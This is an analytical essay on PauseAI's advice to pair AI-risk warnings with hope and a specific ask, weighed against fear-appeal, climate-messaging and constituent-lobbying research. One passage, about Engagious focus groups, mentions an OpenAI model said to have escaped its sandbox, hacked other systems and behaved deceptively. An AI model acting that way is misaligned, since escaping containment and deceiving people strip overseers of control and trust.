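# PauseAI's advice to pair warnings about AI with hope and a concrete action

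## What PauseAI tells its volunteers to say

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that campaigns for a global pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, until people know how to develop it safely and under democratic control. Its members believe that these systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software firm, put his job on hold and founded the movement in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists an international treaty as the main route to a pause. The other route is to interrupt the supply of AI chips, which depends on a handful of companies.

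PauseAI is now a federation of chapters, most of them national, with a small paid central team. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (mid-2026), da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, counted more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred volunteer applications a month. They write that, to keep the message consistent, every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter may add to these but not contradict them, and the global team can revoke its licence to use the PauseAI name.

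PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. PauseAI still listed it among the national chapters in February 2026, but da Rui and Fournes describe it as a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. By early September, PauseAI had formally withdrawn its endorsement. In the statement, which commenters quote under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI objects to attacks on people's character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence.

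### Hope and the grounds for it

PauseAI's advice on hope comes from its *Communication Strategy*, a page of short rules for anyone who speaks for the movement. PauseAI argues that people who hear about the dangers of AI and the race to build it feel dread, which keeps them from acting. It also calls fatalism "comfortable" because someone who has given up hope no longer has to work for a good outcome. It therefore tells volunteers to stress that the case is not lost, and gives them three reasons for saying so.

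One reason for hope PauseAI gives its volunteers is that AGI, artificial general intelligence that would match people across the range of mental work, is not inevitable. Building it takes many highly paid engineers and specialized hardware from a few near-monopolies. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that AI companies use for training, and TSMC makes them using machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. This is a decent argument that a halt is physically possible, but it doesn't bear much on whether anyone with power over those companies will want one.

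PauseAI also cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These bans show that states can agree to give up a technology, but it is less clear how far they apply to AI. Da Rui and Fournes themselves note that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong political constituency behind them. They think an AI treaty will need one, because companies and governments have such strong incentives to keep developing AI.

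The remaining reason for hope is public support. PauseAI's *Email Builder*, a web tool for writing to politicians, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans backed regulation to prevent companies from building superintelligent AI. PauseAI says public support already exists, but there is still no pause. Da Rui and Fournes think this is because almost nobody has organized the many people who worry about AI. They recall that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position at a conference in Brussels and then asked for more public support.

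A hopeful message can claim that the danger is real, that people can avert it, and that the listener's own action would help. PauseAI's grounds for hope all concern whether people can avert the danger, and none gives a particular listener a reason to think her email would change anything.

Elsewhere, PauseAI claims that individual action can achieve a lot, but mostly by assertion. Under the rule "Make individuals feel responsible", the *Communication Strategy* tells readers that there are no adults in the room and that they need to be the ones to act. This appeals to duty, and someone can accept a duty while doubting that it will achieve much. PauseAI's *Take action* page addresses that doubt more directly. It tells visitors that few people are aware of the risks, that their actions "matter more than you think", and that emails to politicians are "completely overpowered", but it offers no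 evidence that contacting politicians works.

PauseAI's leaders have since given two more reasons to offer hope. The first is that the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling. Da Rui and Fournes argue that few people try to stop the race in large part because they are convinced nobody can. On this view, fatalism comforts the fatalist but also contributes to the danger. The second reason is to keep desperate people from violence. After the attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2026, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the violence and linked it to people who feel disempowered and have lost faith in democracy. PauseAI said that it offers "a vision of hope" alongside its warnings, rejected the label "doomer", and called a pause "entirely achievable", which is a stronger claim than saying the case is not lost.

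### The rules that surround it

Offering hope is one of PauseAI's six rules for communicating, and the others limit what a hopeful volunteer can say. PauseAI tells volunteers to use simple language and to defer to experts, because listeners tend to dismiss such an extreme warning as crazy talk. Volunteers can offer hope without sounding cheerful, since PauseAI also tells them to show what they feel, including worry and anger, on the theory that this gives others permission to feel it too.

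A separate list of prohibitions includes "No tactical self-censorship". PauseAI says some AI governance organizations hide how worried they are, or don't push for the policies they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI refuses to do the same, arguing that if everyone did, nobody would be left to tell the truth. Its public writing in 2026 did not soften the warning. *Into the endgame*, which PauseAI published that summer, says that humanity will probably lose control of AI, or see a large-scale catastrophe, with the next generation of systems.

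The rule on uncertainty is harder to apply. PauseAI tells volunteers not to say that AI *will* take over, or that AGI will arrive in a specific number of years. It argues that a significant chance of disaster is enough reason to act, citing the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a grave harm before there is proof it will happen. However, its *Take action* page tells people not to hedge by default and to keep caveats for footnotes or for when someone asks.

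These can fit together. "There is a serious chance that this kills everyone" already expresses uncertainty, so it needs no added caveat. Timelines are more awkward. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, which every chapter must adopt, include the statement that AGI or superintelligence is likely within a decade. "Likely" leaves room for doubt, but a volunteer who has read both documents could fairly wonder how much to say about dates.

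PauseAI also has a playbook for spokespeople, which sets out the minimum that every representative must be able to explain to anyone, "from a journalist to a neighbour", including what the problem is, what PauseAI wants and why that is achievable. It advises them to start with what people already see, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service jobs, rather than with science fiction.

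### Where the ask comes in

Organizers use "ask" to mean a specific action they request of an audience, such as emailing a representative or attending a meeting. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause itself PauseAI's "public ask", but that is a demand on governments. Someone listening to a talk in a library can't grant it, so the volunteer needs to request something smaller.

PauseAI's rule on hope doesn't mention asking listeners to act, but its guide to local organizing does, in a template for pitching the movement to a group. The speaker first says who they are and why they care. They then describe the problem, which they can fit to the audience (a union might hear more about job losses). Next they give a broad vision of the solution and the group's strategy for getting there. They then explain why people should join now and not later, and end with a call to action that listeners can take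 up immediately. The guide's example is next Saturday's meeting of the local group.

Here is an invented illustration of a pitch in that order, for a parents' evening at a school:

> I'm Dana. I drive a school bus, and I started the PauseAI group here in March because I was lying awake over this. Some of the richest companies in the world are trying to build AI that outthinks people, and nobody knows how to keep a system like that under control. Geoffrey Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, puts the chance that AI wipes us out within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. He could be wrong, but I still wouldn't put my kids on a bus with those odds. We want a treaty under which nobody builds the most powerful systems until we know how to do it safely. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a treaty like this is possible. Politicians need to hear from voters about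 it, through letters and meetings. It has to be soon, because the better these systems get, the harder it will be to persuade anyone to stop. We'll be in the library on Thursday at seven, writing to our representatives. I'm bringing the stamps. Who can come?

Dana cites an expert's estimate of the danger and a precedent for the treaty, but gives no reason to think the letters will help. The examples in PauseAI's own template have the same problem. They go from the need for grassroots support to an invitation to a meeting, with no reason to think that one more person there matters.

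The guide also advises volunteers to close a first message to another organization with an ask and next steps. Its sample letter to a climate group ends by asking the group to share PauseAI's details with its own volunteers. A volunteer who recruits a friend should invite the friend to something definite, like a welcome meeting at seven the next evening.

Public teach-ins go furthest in pairing the warning with an action. The sample agenda starts with a presentation on AI risk, PauseAI's treaty proposal and the importance of contacting Congress. Attendees then write letters to their representatives by hand, and the organizers supply envelopes and stamps. PauseAI also tells organizers of film screenings to ask the audience to write to or call Congress immediately afterwards.

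### Making the ask small

Much of PauseAI's practical material breaks the vague and slightly daunting request to "contact your representative" into steps. In the *Email Builder*, the user chooses a recipient, selects a concern and an action from menus, and gets a draft that is complete except for four placeholders: the politician's name, something to thank them for, the country, and the sender's name. PauseAI encourages users to add a personal reason for writing and some recent news, since the template is not always up to date.

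Most of the draft is warning, covering surveys of researchers, the difficulty of controlling a superintelligent system, the speed of progress and the race between countries. It ends with a request that the politician work towards treaty negotiations on compute governance, meaning controls on the computing power used to train AI. The little hope it offers comes mainly from the suggestion that this politician, and this country, could take the lead where nobody else has.

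A newer tool, Activoice, makes taking action even easier. Da Rui and Fournes report that it lets people send a personalized email in under a minute to a representative from a list that each chapter draws up. They defend such light-touch messages by arguing that politicians give more weight to the volume of constituents' letters and the commitment behind them than to the prose. In the *Email Builder*, PauseAI instead tells users that an email will stand out because so few people send one. Both arguments could hold at the movement's present size, but a single email will stand out less as more people use Activoice.

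PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* similarly takes a request that would put most people off, meeting with a congressional office, and breaks it into four steps: booking the meeting, researching the legislator, holding the meeting, and following up. A sample agenda divides half an hour into five minutes for introductions, ten for the issue (including a personal story), five for the ask, and ten for questions and relationship-building. The guide tells readers worried about lacking expertise that most people who meet with congressional offices have none, and that listening to constituents is the staff's job.

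In the guide's sample request, a volunteer asks the representative to co-sponsor a bill requiring evaluations of AI systems above a certain level of capability, a much smaller demand than a pause. PauseAI tells volunteers who have no bill to support to still request something specific, such as that the representative make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it.

PauseAI also wants some asks to be big. Its sign-up page sorts activities by time, from five minutes for sharing posts to five days a week of strategy work. In its growth strategy, PauseAI writes of people already in the movement, "We make big asks and give big responsibilities", because people who feel in control are more likely to act.

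### How firm the rule is

None of the *Communication Strategy*, the organizing guide, the lobbying guide or the growth strategy requires every PauseAI message to end with an action. The strictest wording applies to particular settings: all recruitment "should have a clear ask", organizers should always include next steps at the end of an event, and lobbyists need to make a clear request. For messages in general, the growth strategy says only that PauseAI "often" designs them to explain the problem, explain the solution and inspire action. The *Communication Strategy* is firmer about hope. It uses "we need to" about saying that the case is not lost, but not about making a request.

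PauseAI's messages nonetheless often combine a warning, hope and a concrete action, including messages from its leadership. In a post from about September 2026, *Crunch Time is Now*, Fournes described himself as hopeful, stressed, terrified and ecstatic, told readers "We might actually win this thing", and suggested contacting journalists and legislators, sharing and attending protests, and speaking out in public. He asked people who work in AI safety to drop everything else for several days.

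## How a warning is supposed to lead to action

PauseAI pairs its warnings with hope because of how it thinks people react to hearing that they might all die. *The difficult psychology of existential risk* gives its fullest account of these reactions, and much of it is about why people don't believe the warning. PauseAI blames denial and normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate the chance of a disaster and expect life to carry on as usual. Its example is the World Trade Center attack, where survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and about a thousand people first shut down their computers and finished other office tasks. The warning also clashes with comfortable beliefs, such as that smart people are in charge and will make sure everything is okay. PauseAI thinks listeners escape the discomfort by deciding that AI safety is a cult or a marketing stunt.

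People who do come to believe the warning can then feel powerless. PauseAI compares this to learning that you have cancer, will die sooner than expected, and can do nothing about it. Under the heading "But you can help!", it responds that writing a letter or going to a protest "is not that hard" and that such actions "have a real impact".

People who don't believe a warning about AI need a different response from people who feel powerless. Hope doesn't help someone who thinks the warnings are a marketing stunt, because that person isn't in despair about AI. PauseAI says the fear often sets in only after someone has thought about the topic for a long time, so a volunteer who offers hope in a first conversation may be addressing a fear the listener doesn't have yet. Explaining disbelief as denial is also risky, since some people reject the argument because they find it weak. PauseAI acknowledges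 that every past prediction of the end of the world was wrong, and it asks readers not to be hard on people who think this one is wrong too.

### Witte's model

PauseAI's account resembles the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte wanted to explain why fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to persuade people to act against it, sometimes work and sometimes backfire. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) illustrates the model with road safety campaigns.

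A driver who sees a campaign against speeding first appraises the threat by considering how bad a crash would be (severity) and how likely she is to have one (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she loses interest and does not act. If it frightens her, she then considers what she could do about it. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can carry out the recommended action, which here is driving more slowly. Response efficacy is her belief that doing so would prevent a crash.

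If both beliefs are strong, the model predicts danger control, meaning that she slows down to reduce the danger. If either is weak, she is still frightened but sees no useful way to act, so she manages her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the campaign exaggerates. Witte called this fear control. It could explain why some campaigns backfire, because a more frightening message gives her more fear to manage.

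Witte also devised a score to show which response a person is likely to have. It is the person's standardized efficacy score minus their standardized threat score, where a standardized score is the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. Suppose some parents fill in a questionnaire after a talk about AI. Their threat scores average 15, with a standard deviation of 3, and their efficacy scores average 12, with a standard deviation of 4. One father scores 18 on threat, which is +1, and 8 on efficacy, which is −1, so his result is −1 − 1 = −2. A negative result suggests fear control, so he needs another warning less than he needs reasons to think he can help. A mother who scores 18 on both threat and efficacy gets +1.5 − 1 = +0.5, which suggests danger control.

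The score is crude because it compares people only with others in the same group. The group's average is always zero, so if the talk left everybody hopeless, the least hopeless parents could still score above zero. A parent who felt no threat at all could also score above zero, although the model predicts he would do nothing.

### Four versions of one warning

A speaker might say, "Companies are racing to build AI that nobody knows how to control, and it could kill us all." The model's prediction depends on what she says next.

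If she stops there, she has described a threat about as severe as possible, and her listeners can judge only from their existing beliefs whether they can do anything about it. The model predicts fear control for anyone who believes the warning but doubts that politicians listen.

She could add reassurance: "But it's not too late. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they can ban this." That may persuade people that a treaty is possible, but it doesn't name an action they might feel able to take. Some will also take it to mean that governments will solve the problem, which makes the threat seem smaller and gives them less reason to act.

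A vague ask, such as "So please get involved", isn't much better. Listeners have to work out what getting involved would mean before they can judge whether it would help.

A specific request would be, "Write to your representative tonight. Here is her address and a draft, and it takes ten minutes." Almost anyone would see that they could do this. They may still think nobody will read the letter, and under the model that doubt alone can lead to fear control. The speaker needs to add a sentence that addresses it, perhaps about what this representative did the last time constituents wrote to her, if there is a true example.

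### What the experiments found

Several teams have pooled the experiments on fear appeals, and they mostly report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.3 means the average person who got the message scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

Witte and Allen's review (2000) supported the model, finding that messages that combined high threat with high efficacy changed behavior most. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) converts the review's results to *d*. The effect of response-efficacy statements was 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behavior, and the effect of self-efficacy statements was nearly the same, at 0.35 and 0.25. However, when Witte and Allen tested how threat and efficacy combine, they counted a message as high in efficacy if it had either type of statement,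 so that test can't show which type matters.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria. They required experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, and very few qualified. They concluded that a stronger threat changes behavior only when efficacy is high. Bigsby and Albarracín list that effect as 0.31, from six comparisons. They list the review's estimate for the effect of fear appeals on behavior in general as 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

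Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, reviewed a much larger body of research: 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The comparison groups saw no message, a neutral one or a less frightening one. The average effect of fear appeals on attitudes, intentions and behavior was 0.29. The effect was larger for messages with an efficacy statement, at 0.43 in Bigsby and Albarracín's summary. But Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the stronger prediction that fear appeals without such a statement backfire, and found no support for it.

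The two reviews' findings differ partly because Peters and colleagues looked only at behavior, which is harder to change than an attitude, while Tannenbaum and colleagues combined behavior with other outcomes. Peters and colleagues also had so few studies that their estimates are uncertain. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages from different experiments, and those messages may have differed in more than the efficacy statement.

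People who hear no efficacy statement rely on what they already believe. A smoker, for example, doesn't need a leaflet to know that quitting is good for his lungs. Many of the messages without efficacy statements may therefore have reached people who already felt capable of acting. People new to AI policy have much less to rely on, so a warning about AI without such a statement could do worse than these averages suggest. This is a guess, and one result counts against it. Bigsby and Albarracín examined 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the action it recommended, and the average effect was still positive.

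The newer meta-analysis is the most awkward for PauseAI. Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and coded separately whether a fear appeal said that people could take the recommended action (self-efficacy) and whether it said that the action works (response efficacy). Appeals that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't address whether it works. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). Much of PauseAI's practical material, such as its menus, drafts and stamped envelopes, is meant to make the action easy. Far less of it explains why the action would work, which seems to matter more in this meta-analysis.

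The envelopes may still be worth the money. Only one of the 84 manuscripts varied self-efficacy on its own, so the evidence against it is weak. A stamped envelope also makes a letter easier to send, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. And Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, which favors asking for one letter before a weekly commitment.

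### From fear to behavior

Most of these experiments measure people's stated intentions rather than their behavior. Carey and colleagues pooled 13 experiments on threatening road safety messages, with 3,044 participants. The messages strongly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64) but had almost no effect on driving outcomes (0.03), which were mostly stated intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference.

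Adding coping advice or hope to a warning doesn't reliably help either. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile an online course on preventing diseases such as cancer and diabetes. Some saw only the threat, while others also learned that the diseases were preventable and got practical advice, such as how to do squats. The groups' intentions to change didn't differ significantly, although the study was too small to detect a modest effect. People who felt more capable intended to change more, but this correlation doesn't show that feeling capable caused the stronger intentions.

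Hominski and Lin (2026), in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, tested messages closer to PauseAI's formula. They showed 440 American students one of three messages: facts about HPV, a virus that causes cancer; facts followed by a threat; or facts followed by a threat and then hope. Among unvaccinated students, the message they saw made no significant difference to whether they intended to get the vaccine. Across the whole sample, the three messages also did not produce different emotions, so the hopeful ending may not have made anyone more hopeful.

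Witte's model looks less secure than its popularity suggests, though none of this refutes it. Hominski and Lin cite a critic, Lucy Popova, who argues that the model's 12 core propositions, taken together, lack clear support. The advice to tell people that an action works has better evidence behind it than the claim that frightened people will otherwise turn to fear control.

### When nobody can fix it alone

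About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's sample concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55. Those about environmental or social problems had an average effect close to zero (0.06, from 11 comparisons).

A vaccine can protect the person who gets it even if nobody else does the same, but no one person can stop an AI race. Someone asked to write to a politician will do it only if she believes that a pause would reduce the danger, that a movement could win one, and that her own letter would help the movement. Psychologists use the term "collective efficacy" for the belief that a group can achieve its aim by acting together. She needs this belief, but she could hold it strongly and still not write, because she expects the movement to succeed without her.

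Researchers have run much larger experiments on climate change, which has the same structure. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to none. Some participants learned how much various actions would cut emissions. They then gave higher ratings to how much good those actions would do if many people took them, but they didn't intend to take them any more than the control group did. This fits the distinction between what a group can achieve and what one more person adds, though the rating didn't measure beliefs about what one more person adds.

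The exercise that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It made them angrier and more afraid but did not raise their estimate of how much the actions would achieve. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating action. That is hard to reconcile with the advice from the health literature, and it suggests that frank warnings may motivate people more than one would expect from Witte's model. Making a detailed plan for a chosen action also raised intentions, which partly supports PauseAI's habit of breaking a request into steps.

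It is easy to intend to act, and the largest climate experiment suggests that gloom may prompt only easy actions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Participants could then do up to eight pages of a tedious task, screening numbers for certain digits, to get real trees planted. People who had read the gloomy messages did less of the task than the control group.

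Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some approaches still reduced planting, while five others now increased it. They suggest that making the consequences vivid may have made planting a few trees feel futile, but they didn't test this.

Gloomy messages also lowered support for climate policies among people who started out doubtful or only moderately convinced. This probably matters more to PauseAI than the effect on tree planting, since many of the strangers it talks to are in a similar position on AI. Messages about effective collective action did better on policy support, at least among people who already believed in climate change even modestly, but they did not increase tree planting.

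### Which fear, and which hope

PauseAI says that dread keeps people from acting, and one small study suggests that dread differs from ordinary fear. *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (Gradidge et al., 2026) measured how 418 people in the United Kingdom were feeling at that moment. Support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread, which the paper describes as overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability. If that's right, a warning could still be frightening as long as it didn't make disaster sound certain. But the study measured passing moods, whatever their cause, so it can't show that a message produces dread or that hope would reduce it.

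There is also some evidence for hope, though it came mixed with anger. In the experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, the second most effective exercise for raising intentions asked participants to write a letter to a child they were close to, who would read it as an adult, about their efforts to leave a habitable planet. It made people more hopeful and determined but also angrier, so it's hard to tell which feeling raised intentions. This fits PauseAI's advice to show worry and anger alongside hope. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested a similar letter, which raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, more than any other approach, but also appeared to reduce tree planting.

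## What experiments say about AI warnings and about contacting politicians

Studies of health and climate messages can only suggest how people will react to a warning about AI. The nearest thing to a test of PauseAI's formula for AI warnings is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation, written at Oxford in about 2023. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

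The fear article was the most effective at convincing people of the danger. Roniger asked participants to rate the existential risk from AI from one to seven, and 9% of those who read the fear article chose seven, compared with 2% of the control group. The mixed article came second and the hope article third. Readers found the fear article less credible, which weakened its effect.

The results on a pause fit PauseAI's advice less well. The fear article raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most, and hopeful feelings lowered it. But Roniger's hopeful article said people were already making progress on the risks, and someone who believes that has less reason to want a pause. PauseAI instead offers hope that a pause is achievable, which Roniger didn't test. The result is still a good reason for volunteers not to reassure audiences by telling them how many clever people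 work on AI safety.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the articles weren't statistically significant. Part of the hope article's effect came from readers' belief that regulation would work, which fits health research showing that people respond to being told an action is effective. Readers who felt afraid also tended to support regulation more.

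Roniger also asked whether people intended to read more about the risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The fear article and the hope article each raised these intentions slightly. Roniger doesn't report the same for the mixed article, which was closest to what PauseAI recommends.

This is early evidence. Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect" and admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. With only one article of each kind, any difference between them could come from the wording or examples rather than the emotion. Roniger randomized which article people read but not how they felt, so the findings about hopeful and fearful readers are correlations. None of the articles asked readers to do anything.

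### Which danger people respond to

Later studies of AI messages have mostly compared warnings about different dangers rather than appeals to different emotions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

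Forced choices only rank the messages against each other. If all 18 messages would have persuaded a woman to write to her senator, she would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. Without a group that saw no message, the test can't show whether the extinction messages would persuade anyone. It also measured what people said would persuade them, and it compared topics, so it provides little evidence on whether to add hope or a request for action.

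The researchers also have a stake in the answer. They work for the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilize the public over AI. They use the results to argue for a campaign strategy built on nearer harms. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, but their own focus groups suggest that a worry can be compelling without leading people to write to a politician. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

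The low ranking for existential risk fits other evidence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the catastrophic risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings about extinction do badly because extinction is abstract and people have nothing in their own lives to compare it to. If so, speakers may be able to help by making the risk more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about some harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable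 victim raised it more than versions with statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one about something that hadn't happened.

A real incident may work even better, at least on skeptics. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that July and August, in which people registered their reactions to a script as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were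 horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in the first round now seemed plausible.

These were focus groups with no random assignment, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the story may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that disbelief was a bigger obstacle than despair. Participants who did despair doubted that the remedy would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout any rules or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. A volunteer could answer both worries by explaining how a treaty would be enforced, which is more specific than saying that the case is not lost.

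### What one evening can do

A stark warning doesn't necessarily put people off. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

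Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one. The average rose by only 6 percentage points. The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so it could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

The audience was also unusual, because these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. There was no comparison group, Soares helped write up the results of his own talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The most useful result for PauseAI is probably that, of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The survey didn't cover whether anyone took any action afterwards.

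### The missing test of an ask

None of these studies gives people the same AI warning with and without a specific ask and then counts how many act. PauseAI needs that comparison most, and it wouldn't be hard to run. A chapter could give the same talk in twenty libraries, with paper, stamps and the representative's address on a table by the door. In ten of the libraries, chosen at random, the speaker would end by asking everyone to write a letter before they leave. The chapter would then count the letters. All twenty libraries need the table because otherwise the test would mostly measure the effect of providing supplies.

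*Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment by People's Vote, the main group campaigning against Brexit. The group put a "Write to your MP" tool in a prominent place on its website, then tested on 119,362 supporters whether emails would get more of them to lobby their member of Parliament. The emails worked, which shows that asking people to act can change what they do even when they already have the means. But these people had already joined a campaign on the biggest political issue in the country, so they are more like the people on PauseAI's mailing list than strangers at a library talk.

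### Whether a letter changes a vote

There is real evidence for PauseAI's claim that contacting politicians works, although it comes from a much easier setting.

*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes an experiment by Bergan and Rick Cole on a 2011 bill to make Michigan's public schools adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately put through anyone who agreed. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22.

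An earlier experiment by the same researcher tested emails to legislators in New Hampshire. Its conclusion, which Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reproduces, calls the effect "substantial" and suggests that phone calls might do better. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence, legislators received about three emails each, and support for the bill rose by 20 percentage points (a footnote there says 12). Three emails is few, but each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably doesn't get many.

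Both experiments concern one bill in one state. Bergan warns that the Michigan bill got little press coverage, that the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it, and that contact would presumably matter less on a more prominent or polarizing issue. AI is much more prominent in 2026 than school bullying policy was in 2011, and powerful companies have a lot of money at stake. Members of Congress also hear from far more people than state legislators do. *Writing Your Representatives* cites 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

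The review uses these results to roughly estimate the chance that one message changes the outcome of a legislative vote. It assumes smaller effects than the experiments found, works out how often a few extra votes would have changed an outcome, and scales the answer up for Congress. On average, the chance is about 1 in 15,000 in a legislature like Michigan's and about 1 in 1.9 million in Congress. If thirty people each write a letter at a library event, their combined chance is about 1 in 500 in the state legislature and 1 in 63,000 in Congress. The estimate depends on a lot of guesswork, and the uncertainty range for one message to Congress runs from about 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 17 million.

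Odds like these can still justify ten minutes of someone's time if the bill is important enough, but they don't justify telling a listener that her letter will probably make a difference. They are also a reason to ask for letters about state bills, where one person has more influence, although state legislatures can't sign treaties.

### Form letters and personal ones

PauseAI's *Email Builder* and Activoice make it quick to contact a politician, but that ease may make the messages less effective. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* reports research by the political scientist John Cluverius, who found that the volume of messages had no effect on how legislators responded. His explanation is that a thousand letters used to show that people cared, because each one took effort. An extra email now takes almost no effort, so a thousand of them show much less.

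Both that and the Michigan result weaken PauseAI's case for Activoice. The number of messages alone may not impress politicians, and an email that takes less than a minute shows little commitment.

Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staff said personalized emails influence the lawmakers they work for. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, staff ranked visits above personal messages and personal messages above form letters, though most said form letters had some influence. Staff have a reason to say they listen to voters, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

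*How congressional offices process constituent communication* reports that staffers estimate at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* criticizes advocacy groups for choosing tactics that are quick and easy to measure, and argues that the many messages that result add little to policy debates.

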